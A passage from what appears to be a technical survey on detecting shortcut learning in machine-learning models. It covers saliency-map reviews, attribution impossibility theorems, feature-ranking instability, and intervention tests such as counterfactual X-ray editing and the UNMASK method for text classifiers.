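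These participants had a list of attributes to consider, which an auditor looking for an unsuspected shortcut does not have. Sixt and colleagues also found in pilot studies that people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased, so a review can fail even after someone has noticed the problem.

### Information that people cannot see

The low ratings for explanations could mean that they contain no trace of the shortcut, or that people miss it. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested this by replacing the human reader with a trained classifier. The procedure works as follows:

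1. Train 100 models that rely on a planted signal and 100 that don't.
2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind, and train a classifier to tell which kind of model produced each explanation.
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 30 models of each kind. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score.

A score of 0.5 means that the classifier does no better than guessing. The method comes from information theory. If P₁ and P₀ are the distributions of explanations from the two kinds of model, a perfect classifier's average loss, in bits, is

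1 − D(P₁, P₀),

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Because real classifiers fall short of this ideal, Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

The experiments used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes and a planted signal, which was a small square, a stripe or noise. On the first collection, Integrated Gradients scored between 0.72 and 0.83, and rankings of influential training images scored between 0.80 and 0.89. On the second, Integrated Gradients scored at least 0.98 for all three signals, although people would see nothing suspicious in many of those maps. The classifier was almost always right even on images that lacked the signal and came from classes unrelated to it.

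Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the 2022 similarity measures. They built an ideal explainer that always highlights the right thing and another that produces pure noise. The noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, compared with 1 for the ideal explainer, and their scores on the other measures were almost identical. The Explainer Divergence Score separated them clearly, with 0.51 for the noise and 0.82 for the ideal explainer.

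The two studies can both be right because they tested different things. Cardozo and colleagues tested whether explanations contain a detectable signal, while the experiment with 200 participants tested whether people act on it. A hospital that relies on a person to review heatmaps needs to know whether people act on the signal.

The classifier also had an advantage that an auditor looking for an unknown shortcut would lack. It learned from explanations of 70 models with the same planted signal, and building those models requires knowing the shortcut. The score also doesn't show what the classifier detected. In the artificial test with a stripe, ideal heatmaps for stripe-free images from unrelated classes contained no clue, and the classifier scored 49%, no better than guessing. With real heatmaps for the same kind of image, it scored 69%. It was probably detecting side effects of training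 on altered data, which may show that two groups of models differ but not why.

### Clinicians and biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran a randomised trial, published in *JAMA* in 2023, to test whether heatmaps would protect clinicians from a biased model. According to Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the models in the trial were deliberately biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density.

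| Change in diagnostic accuracy | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The clinicians were 73% accurate without any model. The heatmaps did little to reduce the harm from biased models, even though they were meant to be easy to read. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the maps were "completely focused" on irrelevant parts of the X-ray and that the team had expected clinicians to notice. The trial was a web survey, and the participants were diagnosing patients, not auditing a model. An engineer given the same maps and asked to find a fault in the model might have done better, but many hospitals would depend on clinicians to notice a fault during ordinary work.

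Other experiments are more encouraging. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites a study by Senoner and colleagues in which experts with heatmaps were more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with SmoothGrad maps as well. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant.

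More careful readers may not be enough if the maps for right and wrong predictions look alike. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH chest X-rays and tested each on 303,768 decisions from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and whether this distinguished correct findings from false ones. On NIH images the AUC was 0.48 for one network and 0.52 for the other, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Using the networks' confidence instead gave AUCs of 0.65 and 0.66.

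Adding the map measure to a detector based on confidence never raised its AUC by more than 0.011. For one network, the measure made the detector worse in Hanoi, because predictions whose maps concentrated on the chest were wrong slightly more often at the NIH but less often in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues studied errors in general and did not plant shortcuts, but their result is still a reason not to treat a sensible-looking map as a sign that a prediction is right.

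### Tools that search for the unexpected

Some newer tools search for patterns across many explanations, so that a person doesn't have to examine them one at a time. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, group sounds that recur in a model's explanations and give the groups to people to audit. In recordings with controlled correlations, this uncovered a model that used laughter to predict applause. Heatmap clustering, which exposed the padding on aeroplane photographs, serves the same purpose for images. But Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that clustering works poorly with complex features and when very few images break the link between shortcut and label, which is the case when a shortcut is strong.

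Other tools generate new images, so they don't depend on the auditor's data containing the right example. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) planted 12 triggers in image models and found that 16 attribution tools often failed to identify them, even on images that contained the trigger. It also tested seven methods that generate images to reveal what a model responds to. According to *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), people using the results of that study picked the correct trigger from eight options 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A competition entry later set a new record. Multiple choice is easier than a real audit, though, because the correct answer is among the options.

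In *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023), a radiologist looked for suspicious features in synthetic chest X-rays, such as catheters, which a model could mistake for signs of disease. Three radiologists then found many of the same features in the real X-rays. This is a practical way to add candidates to the list of forbidden features before testing for them.

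### What a clean set of maps is worth

Suppose a review of the maps finds no problem. Let s be the probability that such a review raises an alarm for a model with a shortcut, and f the probability that it raises one for a sound model. After a review without an alarm, the odds that the model has a shortcut are

prior odds × (1 − s)/(1 − f).

If a reviewer is as likely to report a shortcut when there is none (f) as when there is one (s), the review is no evidence either way. In the study by Sixt and colleagues, 59% of the participants who saw the plain grid identified the colour bias, and 4% wrongly suspected the background. With these rates, a clean review by one person would lower a 20% chance of a shortcut to about 10%. This is a rough estimate for a favourable case, because the participants were asked about colour by name. If nobody has suggested the shortcut, s is likely to be lower. With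 an assumed s of 30% and f of 10%, the chance falls only from 20% to 16%.

The value of s also depends on the shortcut and on the images. Reviewers have a reasonable chance of seeing a tag but very little chance of seeing blur, and they can only see a tag in images that contain it. If 1% of images have the tag and a reviewer looks at 50 random ones, there is about a 60% chance that none of them has it.

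A developer can estimate both rates by including models with planted shortcuts in the review without telling the reviewers which they are. Without this control, finding no problem in the maps is weak evidence that a model has no shortcut, and should barely change the conclusion of a safety argument. An alarm is more useful, even if it may be false, because it points to a feature that a tester can change to see whether the output changes too.

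## What can attributions not establish, even in principle?

A better baseline, a more suitable method or a more attentive reviewer might have prevented some of the failures described so far. Other limits are mathematical, and no choice of reviewer or software settings can remove them. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that an attribution from SHAP or Integrated Gradients can fail to show whether a model responds to a feature at all. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no full ranking of their importance can stay accurate every time a developer retrains the model.

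### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

Suppose a model f has one input, z, which can take any value from −1 to 1. A tester wants to know whether small changes to z around 0 affect the output. The baseline is the uniform distribution on [−1, 1]. Because z is the only feature, completeness alone determines its attribution, which must be f(0) − E[f(X)], where X is drawn from the baseline.

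Consider the model f(z) = 8 · max(0, |z| − 0.5) at the input z = 0. Its output is 0 between −0.5 and 0.5 and rises to 4 at z = ±1. The output averages 1 over the baseline, so z gets an attribution of 0 − 1 = −1, although small changes around 0 have no effect. The model f(z) = z has a slope of 1 everywhere, but its output at z = 0 equals its baseline average of 0, so z gets an attribution of 0. A tester who treats a large attribution as a sign of reliance would be wrong about both models.

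Reversing the rule would not help either. Write r(z) for max(0, |z| − 0.5), and add two more models:

| Model | Behaviour near z = 0 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| f(z) = 0 | Flat | 0 |
| f(z) = z | Slope 1 | 0 |
| f(z) = 8r(z) | Flat | −1 |
| f(z) = z + 8r(z) | Slope 1 | −1 |

Each attribution fits one model that is flat near 0 and another that is not, so the tester cannot tell from either number whether the model is flat there. The attribution depends on what the model does far from the input. Replacing the 8 with any other number c changes the attribution to −c/8 but leaves the model unchanged between −0.5 and 0.5.

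### The theorem and its proof

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the check as a hypothesis test. The tester looks only at the attributions and raises an alarm with some probability, which may be 0 or 1. The test's specificity is the probability that it stays silent for a model that ignores the feature, and its sensitivity is the probability that it raises an alarm for a model that responds. Both refer to the model on which the test does worst. For any complete and linear attribution method, the theorem states that

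specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

If a test based on attributions catches each model that responds to a feature with a probability of at least 90%, it must also raise a false alarm at least 90% of the time (or arbitrarily close to that) on some models that ignore the feature. A tester can reach this limit, where sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, without looking at the model. Raising an alarm at random 30% of the time, for instance, gives a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. The same limit applies to any two behaviours the tester wants to tell apart, so attributions can't settle, for example, whether a loan applicant should raise or lower some number to improve their score.

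The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input, and that part of the baseline lies outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the chosen behaviour inside that range with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this if the chosen behaviour is itself piecewise linear.

The proof generalises the table above:

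1. Choose two behaviours for the feature, such as flat and rising, and any number φ.
2. Build a model that is flat within the range of interest and ignores all other features. By linearity, the feature's attribution is the same as if it were the only input. By completeness, that is the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline.
3. Outside the range, tilt the straight-line pieces until the attribution equals φ. This is always possible, because part of the baseline lies there.
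4. Build a second model in the same way that rises within the range and also has attribution φ.
5. The test sees the same attributions for both models, so it raises an alarm with the same probability h. Its specificity is therefore at most 1 − h and its sensitivity at most h, and the two add up to at most 1.

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. It gives 0, 1, 0 and 1 for the four models in the table, which is correct for small changes. For larger changes, it can miss a feature's effect, as it does with saturation.

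The theorem also doesn't cover what would happen if a feature took its baseline value, which matters a lot in practice. If a tester wants to know the effect of erasing a hospital tag, and the baseline is an image without the tag, the attribution at least concerns the right change. It equals the effect of that change if the model has no interactions between features, but otherwise it is an average whose terms can cancel. Suppose a tag raises the score by 0.4 on X-rays with an opacity and lowers it by 0.4 on X-rays without one. On an X-ray with both, and a baseline with neither, the tag's Shapley value is zero, yet erasing the tag would lower the score by 0.4.

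People draw conclusions from zeros like this one. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who analyzed cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival.

### Do trained models behave like the worst case?

The theorem describes a worst case over all possible models, and this worst case may have little bearing on trained models, because nobody builds a hospital's model by hand to defeat an attribution method. The theorem also does not give the fraction of trained models for which attributions mislead.

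The problem also appears among randomly chosen models in a class too simple for the theorem to cover. Suppose f(z) = az² − z, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the attribution is computed at z = 1. If the baseline averages 0 and its square averages between ½ and 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for more than a quarter of the models. But this distribution of a is as artificial as a hand-built counterexample, so trained networks are better evidence.

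Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five were tables, covering wines, credit applications, chess positions, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone, and three were collections of small images. They took 20 test examples per dataset, moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the output. They then tested whether the attributions could predict whether raising or lowering the feature gave the higher output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

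SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, perhaps because those networks were simple enough for the local slope to be a good guide. On images, all the methods were close to guessing. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with average feature values as its baseline than with minimum values, but a tester couldn't have known this in advance. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on altered inputs instead.

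These results answer the objection for small changes to single features. They are less relevant to shortcuts in images, because each "feature" was one pixel and the changes were slight. A hospital tag covers many pixels, and a tester would erase it completely. The experiments with planted tags are better evidence for that case. In those experiments, the maps highlighted a tag that the model used, but often also highlighted one that it did not use.

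### What would make an attribution informative?

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask which restrictions on a model would make its explanations informative. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that the model's output for the explained input leaves open. SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the tree is shallow. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if its slopes and curvature are low.

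An attribution therefore needs to come with evidence that the model is simple. This is easy for a decision tree, whose levels can be counted, but much harder for a large neural network, which would need an established limit on its curvature. A limit on the slope alone is not enough for SHAP or Integrated Gradients, because f(z) = 0 and f(z) = z both have slopes of at most 1 and both give an attribution of 0. An explanation can also count as "informative" by ruling out one pattern of predictions and still be far from showing that the model ignores a feature.

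Combining many attributions can also reveal more than a single one. Under f(z) = z the attribution is 0 at z = 0, but it equals z at every other point, so its average size over the baseline is 0.5. For the constant model the average is 0. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) proves that a near-zero average justifies discarding a feature, provided that the user both computes the SHAP values and averages them over a distribution in which the features vary independently. Shuffling each column of a table separately produces such a distribution. The original data are not suitable, because a model's reliance on a feature may show only in combinations that the data lack, such as a tag without an opacity.

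### When correlation makes a legitimate feature look suspicious

An attribution also can't show why a model uses a feature. Suppose the brightness of a patch of lung is d + e, where d comes from disease and e comes from the X-ray's exposure, which is unrelated to the disease. The brightness of the background is just e. The best model subtracts the background from the patch, leaving d. Because the model relies on the background, a faithful attribution method assigns the background some importance, and a tester might report that the model uses a shortcut. But the model uses the background to remove the effect of exposure, and the background alone predicts nothing about the disease.

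Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists common methods that give suppressors non-zero importance, including SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and permutation importance. These scores are correct if the aim is to find out what the model relies on, but they don't show that the feature is related to the outcome, or that the model would be safer without it. In this example, a model without access to the background would misclassify a change of exposure as disease.

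### No ranking survives retraining

Reports on a model often rank its features, for instance by the average size of their SHAP values. The result of Caraker and colleagues concerns collinear features, which are so strongly correlated that a model can use one in place of another. They define a ranking as faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model gives j the higher attribution. It is stable if it stays the same for every retrained version of the model, and complete if it decides every pair without ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness of an attribution method.)

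The theorem assumes what the researchers call the Rashomon property. This means that for any two features j and k in a collinear group, training can produce one model that gives j the higher attribution and another that gives it to k. Under this assumption, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say j. If the ranking is also stable, it must put j first even for the model that gives k the higher attribution. A ranking faithful to that model would put k first, so this ranking is not faithful.

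The proof depends heavily on its assumption, so it matters how often that assumption holds. If the data and the training procedure treat two features exactly alike, each order of importance is equally likely, and any fixed ranking is wrong for half of the models. Caraker and colleagues found something close to this in a standard dataset of breast tumours. They trained 50 models with XGBoost, a popular program for gradient boosting, changing the random seed each time. Two measurements called "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped at a rate of 48% (the maximum is 50%). The order of two other features, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, flipped at a rate of only 2%.

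The problem therefore arises when features are both strongly correlated and similarly important. The researchers found three correlated pairs of features but no unstable rankings in data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an online lender.

Part of the measured instability came from the evaluation, because each new seed also changed which patients were in the test set. With a fixed test set, the number of pairs with a flip rate above 10% fell from 162 to 102, out of 435. Neural networks were less stable than boosted trees on the same data, with 380 unstable pairs. Sampling error in Kernel SHAP explains only a small part of this, since repeated explanations of a single network produced 47 unstable pairs.

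Fixing the seed makes a ranking reproducible, but the ranking is still arbitrary. When Caraker and colleagues switched off XGBoost's random sampling of rows and columns, all 50 seeds gave the same ranking. When they then trained each model on a different 80% of the data, the rankings differed again.

### How uneven can the attributions be?

Gradient boosting builds a model from a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. If two features carry nearly the same information, the one that the first tree happens to pick removes much of the signal they share, leaving the other with less to offer later trees. Caraker and colleagues model this with a formula. Out of T splits, the feature that goes first gets T/(2 − ρ²) and the other gets (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. If attributions are proportional to the number of splits, the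 ratio between them is

1/(1 − ρ²).

At ρ = 0.9, the first feature gets about 84% of the splits and the second gets 16%, a ratio of about 5.3, even though both predict equally well.

The imbalance was much smaller in the researchers' own tests, where the ratio of splits at ρ = 0.9 was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. Attributions were also not strictly proportional to splits. The attribution per split typically varied by about a third of its average for trees with a single split, and by two thirds for trees of depth six. Caraker and colleagues describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction, and a corrected version fits only the simplest trees well. Among other kinds of model, the ratio is infinite for lasso, a form of linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest, and approaches 1 for a random forest, where the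 trees do not build on each other.

The theorem therefore deserves more trust than the formula. Caraker and colleagues checked both in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The theorem assumes only the Rashomon property, while the formula also needs assumptions about how boosting distributes its splits, which were entered as axioms. The check establishes that the ratio follows from those axioms, but not that the axioms describe real models. Measurements show that they do so only loosely.

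A bigger model does not solve the problem. A companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), compared several approaches on synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9. On a stability scale where 1 is perfect, the usual practice of explaining the single best model scored 0.958, one large model with about 15,000 trees scored 0.938, and averaging over separately trained models scored about 0.977. As a single series of trees grew longer, importance became more concentrated on one feature of the group.

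### How common is the problem?

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and trained 20 XGBoost models on each. In 71 of the datasets, at least one pair of features had a correlation above 0.5. In 52 of the 77 (68%), at least one such pair changed order in more than 10% of the models. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

The researchers consider 68% a lower bound, because 20 models will often miss a pair whose true rate is just above 10%. But chance can also inflate the figure. A pair with a true rate of 5% has about a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold, and one crossing is enough for the whole dataset to count as unstable. If a dataset had 20 of these pairs and they behaved independently, the chance of wrongly counting it as unstable would be almost 80%. This may partly explain why datasets with many features did so much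 worse. A flip between two unimportant features also counts as much as one at the top of the ranking.

The survey is good evidence that unstable rankings are common in benchmark data, but it doesn't show that 68% of rankings are misleading about anything important. When the researchers repeated the analysis on eight datasets with different training settings, between 50% and 75% of the rankings were unstable.

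### Averaging over many models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training M models separately and averaging their attributions, which reduces the variance to 1/M of a single model's. They recommend at least 25 models. In one test on synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models cut the rate of flips from 18.7% to 3.7%. Their full method, called DASH, also selects models that differ in which features they use. DASH was no more stable than plain averaging over different seeds on the synthetic data, but on the breast tumour data it scored 0.925 for stability, compared with about 0.86 for plain averaging.

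The number of models needed depends on how close the two features are. Let Δ be the true difference between their average attributions and σ the standard deviation of that difference from one model to the next. To get the order wrong no more than 5% of the time, one needs about

M = 2.71 · σ²/Δ².

For worst perimeter and worst area, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so M is about 120. With 25 models, this pair still flipped 29.8% of the time. The researchers report a rate of zero with 50 models, but they had only 50 models to draw from, so that rate probably comes from comparing one average with itself.

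If two features are equally important, averaging will never settle their order. The gap between their averages shrinks as M grows, but its sign stays random. The researchers therefore divide the average gap by its standard error, σ/√M, and report a tie if the result is below 1.96. This gives up completeness to keep the ranking stable. A developer could instead remove one of the two features, which avoids the tie but changes the model's predictions.

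### An average describes the training procedure

Suppose that opacities and hospital tags almost always appear together in the training data, and that a developer trains 25 models. The tag gets no attribution in 24 of them and 50% in the other. Its average attribution is 2%, which would pass a 5% limit. A check based on the average would therefore miss the one model that uses the tag, and the hospital might deploy that model.

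Averaging attributions over retrained models shows which features models trained in this way tend to use. This helps a developer choosing between training procedures, or a scientist who wants findings that others can replicate. But a patient gets a prediction from a single trained model. Caraker and colleagues note that averaging changes the explanation but not the deployed model. For debugging that model, they suggest reporting its own SHAP values next to the average, with a warning about instability.

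Their simulation of loan decisions shows that the two questions can have different answers. They trained 25 models on 10,000 artificial applications with five correlated kinds of income. For 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on the model. Averaging across the models gave every applicant one stable reason. But if the lender uses only one of the models, that reason may not be the one that led to the rejection.

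Caraker and colleagues also argue that when features are collinear, auditing a model for reliance on a stand-in for a protected attribute, such as a postcode that reveals race, is a coin flip. This is true for an auditor who retrains the model and examines the copy. But two auditors who examine the deployed model itself, with the same method and baseline, will get the same answer apart from sampling error. Whether that answer is correct depends on the limits that Bilodeau and colleagues identified, not on retraining.

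The average of the 25 models' attributions describes the deployed system if the developer deploys all 25 and averages their outputs. Shapley values are linear in the model, so with a shared baseline, the average attribution is exactly the attribution for the averaged output. A developer who releases a single model has to check that model, and check again after each retraining, because the new version may rely on a different input from a collinear group.

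## What does changing the input directly show?

An intervention test checks for reliance directly by changing the feature and running the model again, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. In the toy X-ray model, erasing a hospital's tag from an image that also shows an opacity lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.5. If the hospital treats any score above 0.6 as pneumonia, erasing the tag changes the diagnosis, which proves that the model relies on the tag for that patient.

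### Counting flips

To find out how often the tag matters, a tester can proceed as follows:

1. Choose the feature and the change to make, such as erasing the tag where it appears and adding it where it doesn't.
2. Draw a random sample of images from the setting in which the hospital will use the model.
3. Make a second version of each image that differs only in the tag.
4. Run the model on both versions, record the change in score, and count the pairs in which the decision flips.
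5. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the flip rate.

If x of n pairs flip, the 95% upper bound is the value of p that solves

Σₖ₌₀ˣ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05.

The left side is the chance of seeing x flips or fewer when the true rate is p. With no flips, it reduces to the earlier (1 − p)ⁿ, and the bound on p is about 0.1% for 3,000 pairs. One flip raises the bound to 0.16%, and ten raise it to 0.57%.

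The bound holds only for the kinds of images and edits the tester sampled. On X-rays of healthy lungs, adding the tag raises the toy model's score from 0.1 to 0.4, still below 0.6. If all 3,000 images showed healthy lungs, the tester would count no flips, even though the model relies on the tag in every one. The tester would see that reliance in the recorded changes in score.

The pairs also have to be independent. Ten X-rays from each of 300 patients may be closer to 300 independent pairs than to 3,000, and the bound would then be closer to 1%. A clinic that supplies few of the images needs its own sample, because its flip rate can be high even when the overall rate is low. If 300 pairs from that clinic produced no flips, its rate would be below about 1%.

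Erasing a tag takes one edit per image, but testing every shade its pixels could take is much harder. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this needs if the model's slope never exceeds a known limit L. Let δ be how far a feature may move and ε the smallest change in output that matters. By trying n random values of one feature, a tester can catch a sensitive model with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

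and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a 92% chance. For ten pixels that vary separately, a 90% chance takes roughly 20,000 runs, and the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. It's usually more practical to test a few realistic changes than every possible one.

### Ways to edit an input

In a table, the tester changes an input by overwriting a cell. The edit is exact, but related columns may have to change too, since a record with a new date of birth and the old age is inconsistent. If a feature has many possible values, the tester needs to try several, because a model may treat two postcodes alike and a third differently.

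A tester can paste a tag into an image or paint over an existing one. The painted patch may itself affect the output, so DeGrave and colleagues compared their marker swaps with swaps of random patches. The same approach works for borders, and *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* studies how predictions shift when the frame around an X-ray changes.

Some attributes affect the whole image, so there is no region to paint over. One is the view, the direction in which the X-rays pass through the chest. Patients too ill to stand are more often X-rayed from front to back, so a model can use the view as a shortcut for disease. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) introduces RadCF, an image generator for such edits. The software runs the generator backwards to recover the random noise that would have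 produced the real X-ray. It then changes the attribute and runs the generator forwards from the same noise, which should preserve the rest of the patient's anatomy.

Xing and colleagues used RadCF to test ten classifiers for pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs. They had trained the classifiers on data with increasingly strong correlations between view and effusion. Changing only the view altered 11% of predictions when no correlation was added and 47% when the correlation was strongest. All ten classifiers had an AUC between 0.72 and 0.84 on real images, so it would not have exposed the shortcut.

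Testers usually have to reword a text to change one of its features, because deleting a word such as "not" can also change the correct answer. They then have to check that the new wording means the same as the original.

### When an edit changes too much or too little

An edit that changes something else can make a model look as if it relies on the feature when it doesn't. An edit that leaves the feature in place can hide reliance. Xing and colleagues check their generator for both problems in three ways:

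- **Composition.** If the tester requests no change, the generator should return the original image.
- **Reversibility.** Changing an attribute and then changing it back should also return the original.
- **Effectiveness.** Separate classifiers should detect the requested change and find the other attributes unaltered.

RadCF changed the view in 99.6% of cases, but the separate classifier found the original effusion status in only 72.6% of the edited images. It did so in 80.7% of images after edits to the patient's apparent sex. The classifier may also make mistakes on unedited images, so these figures don't show exactly how often the edits altered the signs of effusion. Some view edits probably did, so part of the 11% could be a correct response to those changes. The rise from 11% to 47% is better evidence of a shortcut than either figure alone.

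General-purpose image generators can be worse at changing one feature without altering others. When Xing and colleagues asked one called SDXL to change only the effusion, a classifier recognised the patient's original sex in 68% of the results, compared with 97.6% for a radiology generator they had adapted.

Failed edits matter most for a claim that a model does not use a feature. When RadCF edited medical devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the classifier detected the requested change only 72.9% of the time. If the other 27% or so of edits failed at random, about 27% of the flips would be missed, and a 0.1% upper bound on the flip rate should be nearly 0.14%.

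In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) present a tool that adds a disease to a real X-ray in response to a written request. Two radiologists, one still in training, judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For six of the eight diseases, they found the requested disease in 89% to 99% of the images. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, which had rates of only 76% and 70%.

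Cooke and colleagues then tested four existing models that each detect several diseases. Adding one disease also changed the predictions for others. In Ark+, the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points. The researchers conclude that the models use one disease as a shortcut for another.

That conclusion is stronger for some pairs of diseases than for others. The radiologists saw an enlarged heart in at least 35% of the images edited to show something else, so a model that predicted an enlarged heart may have been right. It is harder to explain why adding fluid in the lungs should affect the prediction for a hernia. Cooke and colleagues also warn that the edits may introduce changes that a model can detect but no radiologist can see.

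Training a new model on the edited images largely removed the shortcuts. But every edited image had exactly one added disease, and the new model tended to underestimate other diseases when one was present. A model trained on edited images can learn patterns specific to the editing tool, so it also needs to be tested on edits from another source.

### UNMASK: finding and testing shortcuts in text

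Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, combine an automated search for shortcuts with an intervention test. Their main task is natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They tested two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, because earlier research had established some of the shortcuts each one uses. The procedure, also called UNMASK, has six steps:

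1. GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for "never" or "not" in the hypothesis.
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and software merges duplicates. This reduced 625 suggestions to 172.
3. Statistical tests keep the patterns that correlate with a label, both in one part of the data and in a held-out part. The ten highest-scoring patterns go forward.
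4. A two-proportion test screens for patterns that seem to influence the model's predictions.
5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B works out the label without seeing the intended one. Failed attempts go back to GPT-4o with feedback.
6. The researchers compare the model's predictions before and after each accepted rewrite.

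The screening in step 4 uses examples in which the pattern points to the wrong label. Suppose 400 examples contain "never" but are not contradictions, and the model calls 60 of them (15%) contradictions. Suppose it makes the same mistake on 80 of 1,000 examples (8%) without the word. The test statistic is

z = (r₁ − r₀) / √[r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)],

where r₁ and r₀ are the two rates, n₁ and n₀ are the group sizes, and r is the rate for both groups together. Here z is about 3.9, well above the 2.33 needed at the 1% level that Ravuru and Srivastava use. All ten patterns passed this screen on both models. But examples with "never" may differ from the others in further ways, so passing doesn't show that the word itself affects the model.

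Step 6 tests this directly. For each rewritten example, the researchers calculate

Δp = p(label | rewritten text) − p(label | original text),

where the label is the one that the pattern suggests. They count a pattern as a confirmed shortcut if the average Δp is below −0.03 and a paired t-test is significant at the 1% level. This confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT but only six on RoBERTa, with the same result for three random seeds. The table shows five of the ten.

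| Pattern | Label it suggests | Average change for BERT (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Supports | −15.0 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neither | −11.1 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradicts | −7.9 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| "There" or "is" in premise, "no" in hypothesis | Contradicts | −6.8 | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
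| "Always" in premise, "never" in hypothesis | Contradicts | −7.4 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

Of the ten patterns, the last had the strongest correlation with its label, with an odds ratio of 10. Ravuru and Srivastava take it as an example of a correlation in the data that the models don't use. The evidence is weak, because only 27 examples passed the checks. They calculated that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. The average change was also larger than for two patterns they confirmed on BERT, so it would be fairer to describe the result as "undecided" than as "not used".

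The quality of the rewrites affects the other results too. A reviewer checked 100 accepted rewrites, 50 from the language inference task and 50 from a second task on toxic comments. The pattern was gone in 98 and the label was still correct in 94, but for language inference the label was correct in only 45 of 50. If a model responded perfectly to the other 10%, its average prediction could shift by up to 10 points without any shortcut. That is as large as several of the measured effects, though the reviewer counted borderline cases as failures. Incorrect labels are a less likely explanation for some patterns, because RoBERTa was given the same rewrites as BERT and barely reacted to the fourth pattern in the table.

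On the toxic comments, UNMASK confirmed all ten patterns on both models. Seven concerned race, religion, sexual orientation or related social issues, and removing them lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 43 to 52 percentage points in one BERT model. But the rewrites removed all of a comment's patterns at once, so each figure is an upper limit on that pattern's own effect. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten were still confirmed on BERT. The largest effect, 67 percentage points, came from insults such as "idiot", which are reasonable evidence of toxicity, so not every confirmed pattern is a shortcut.

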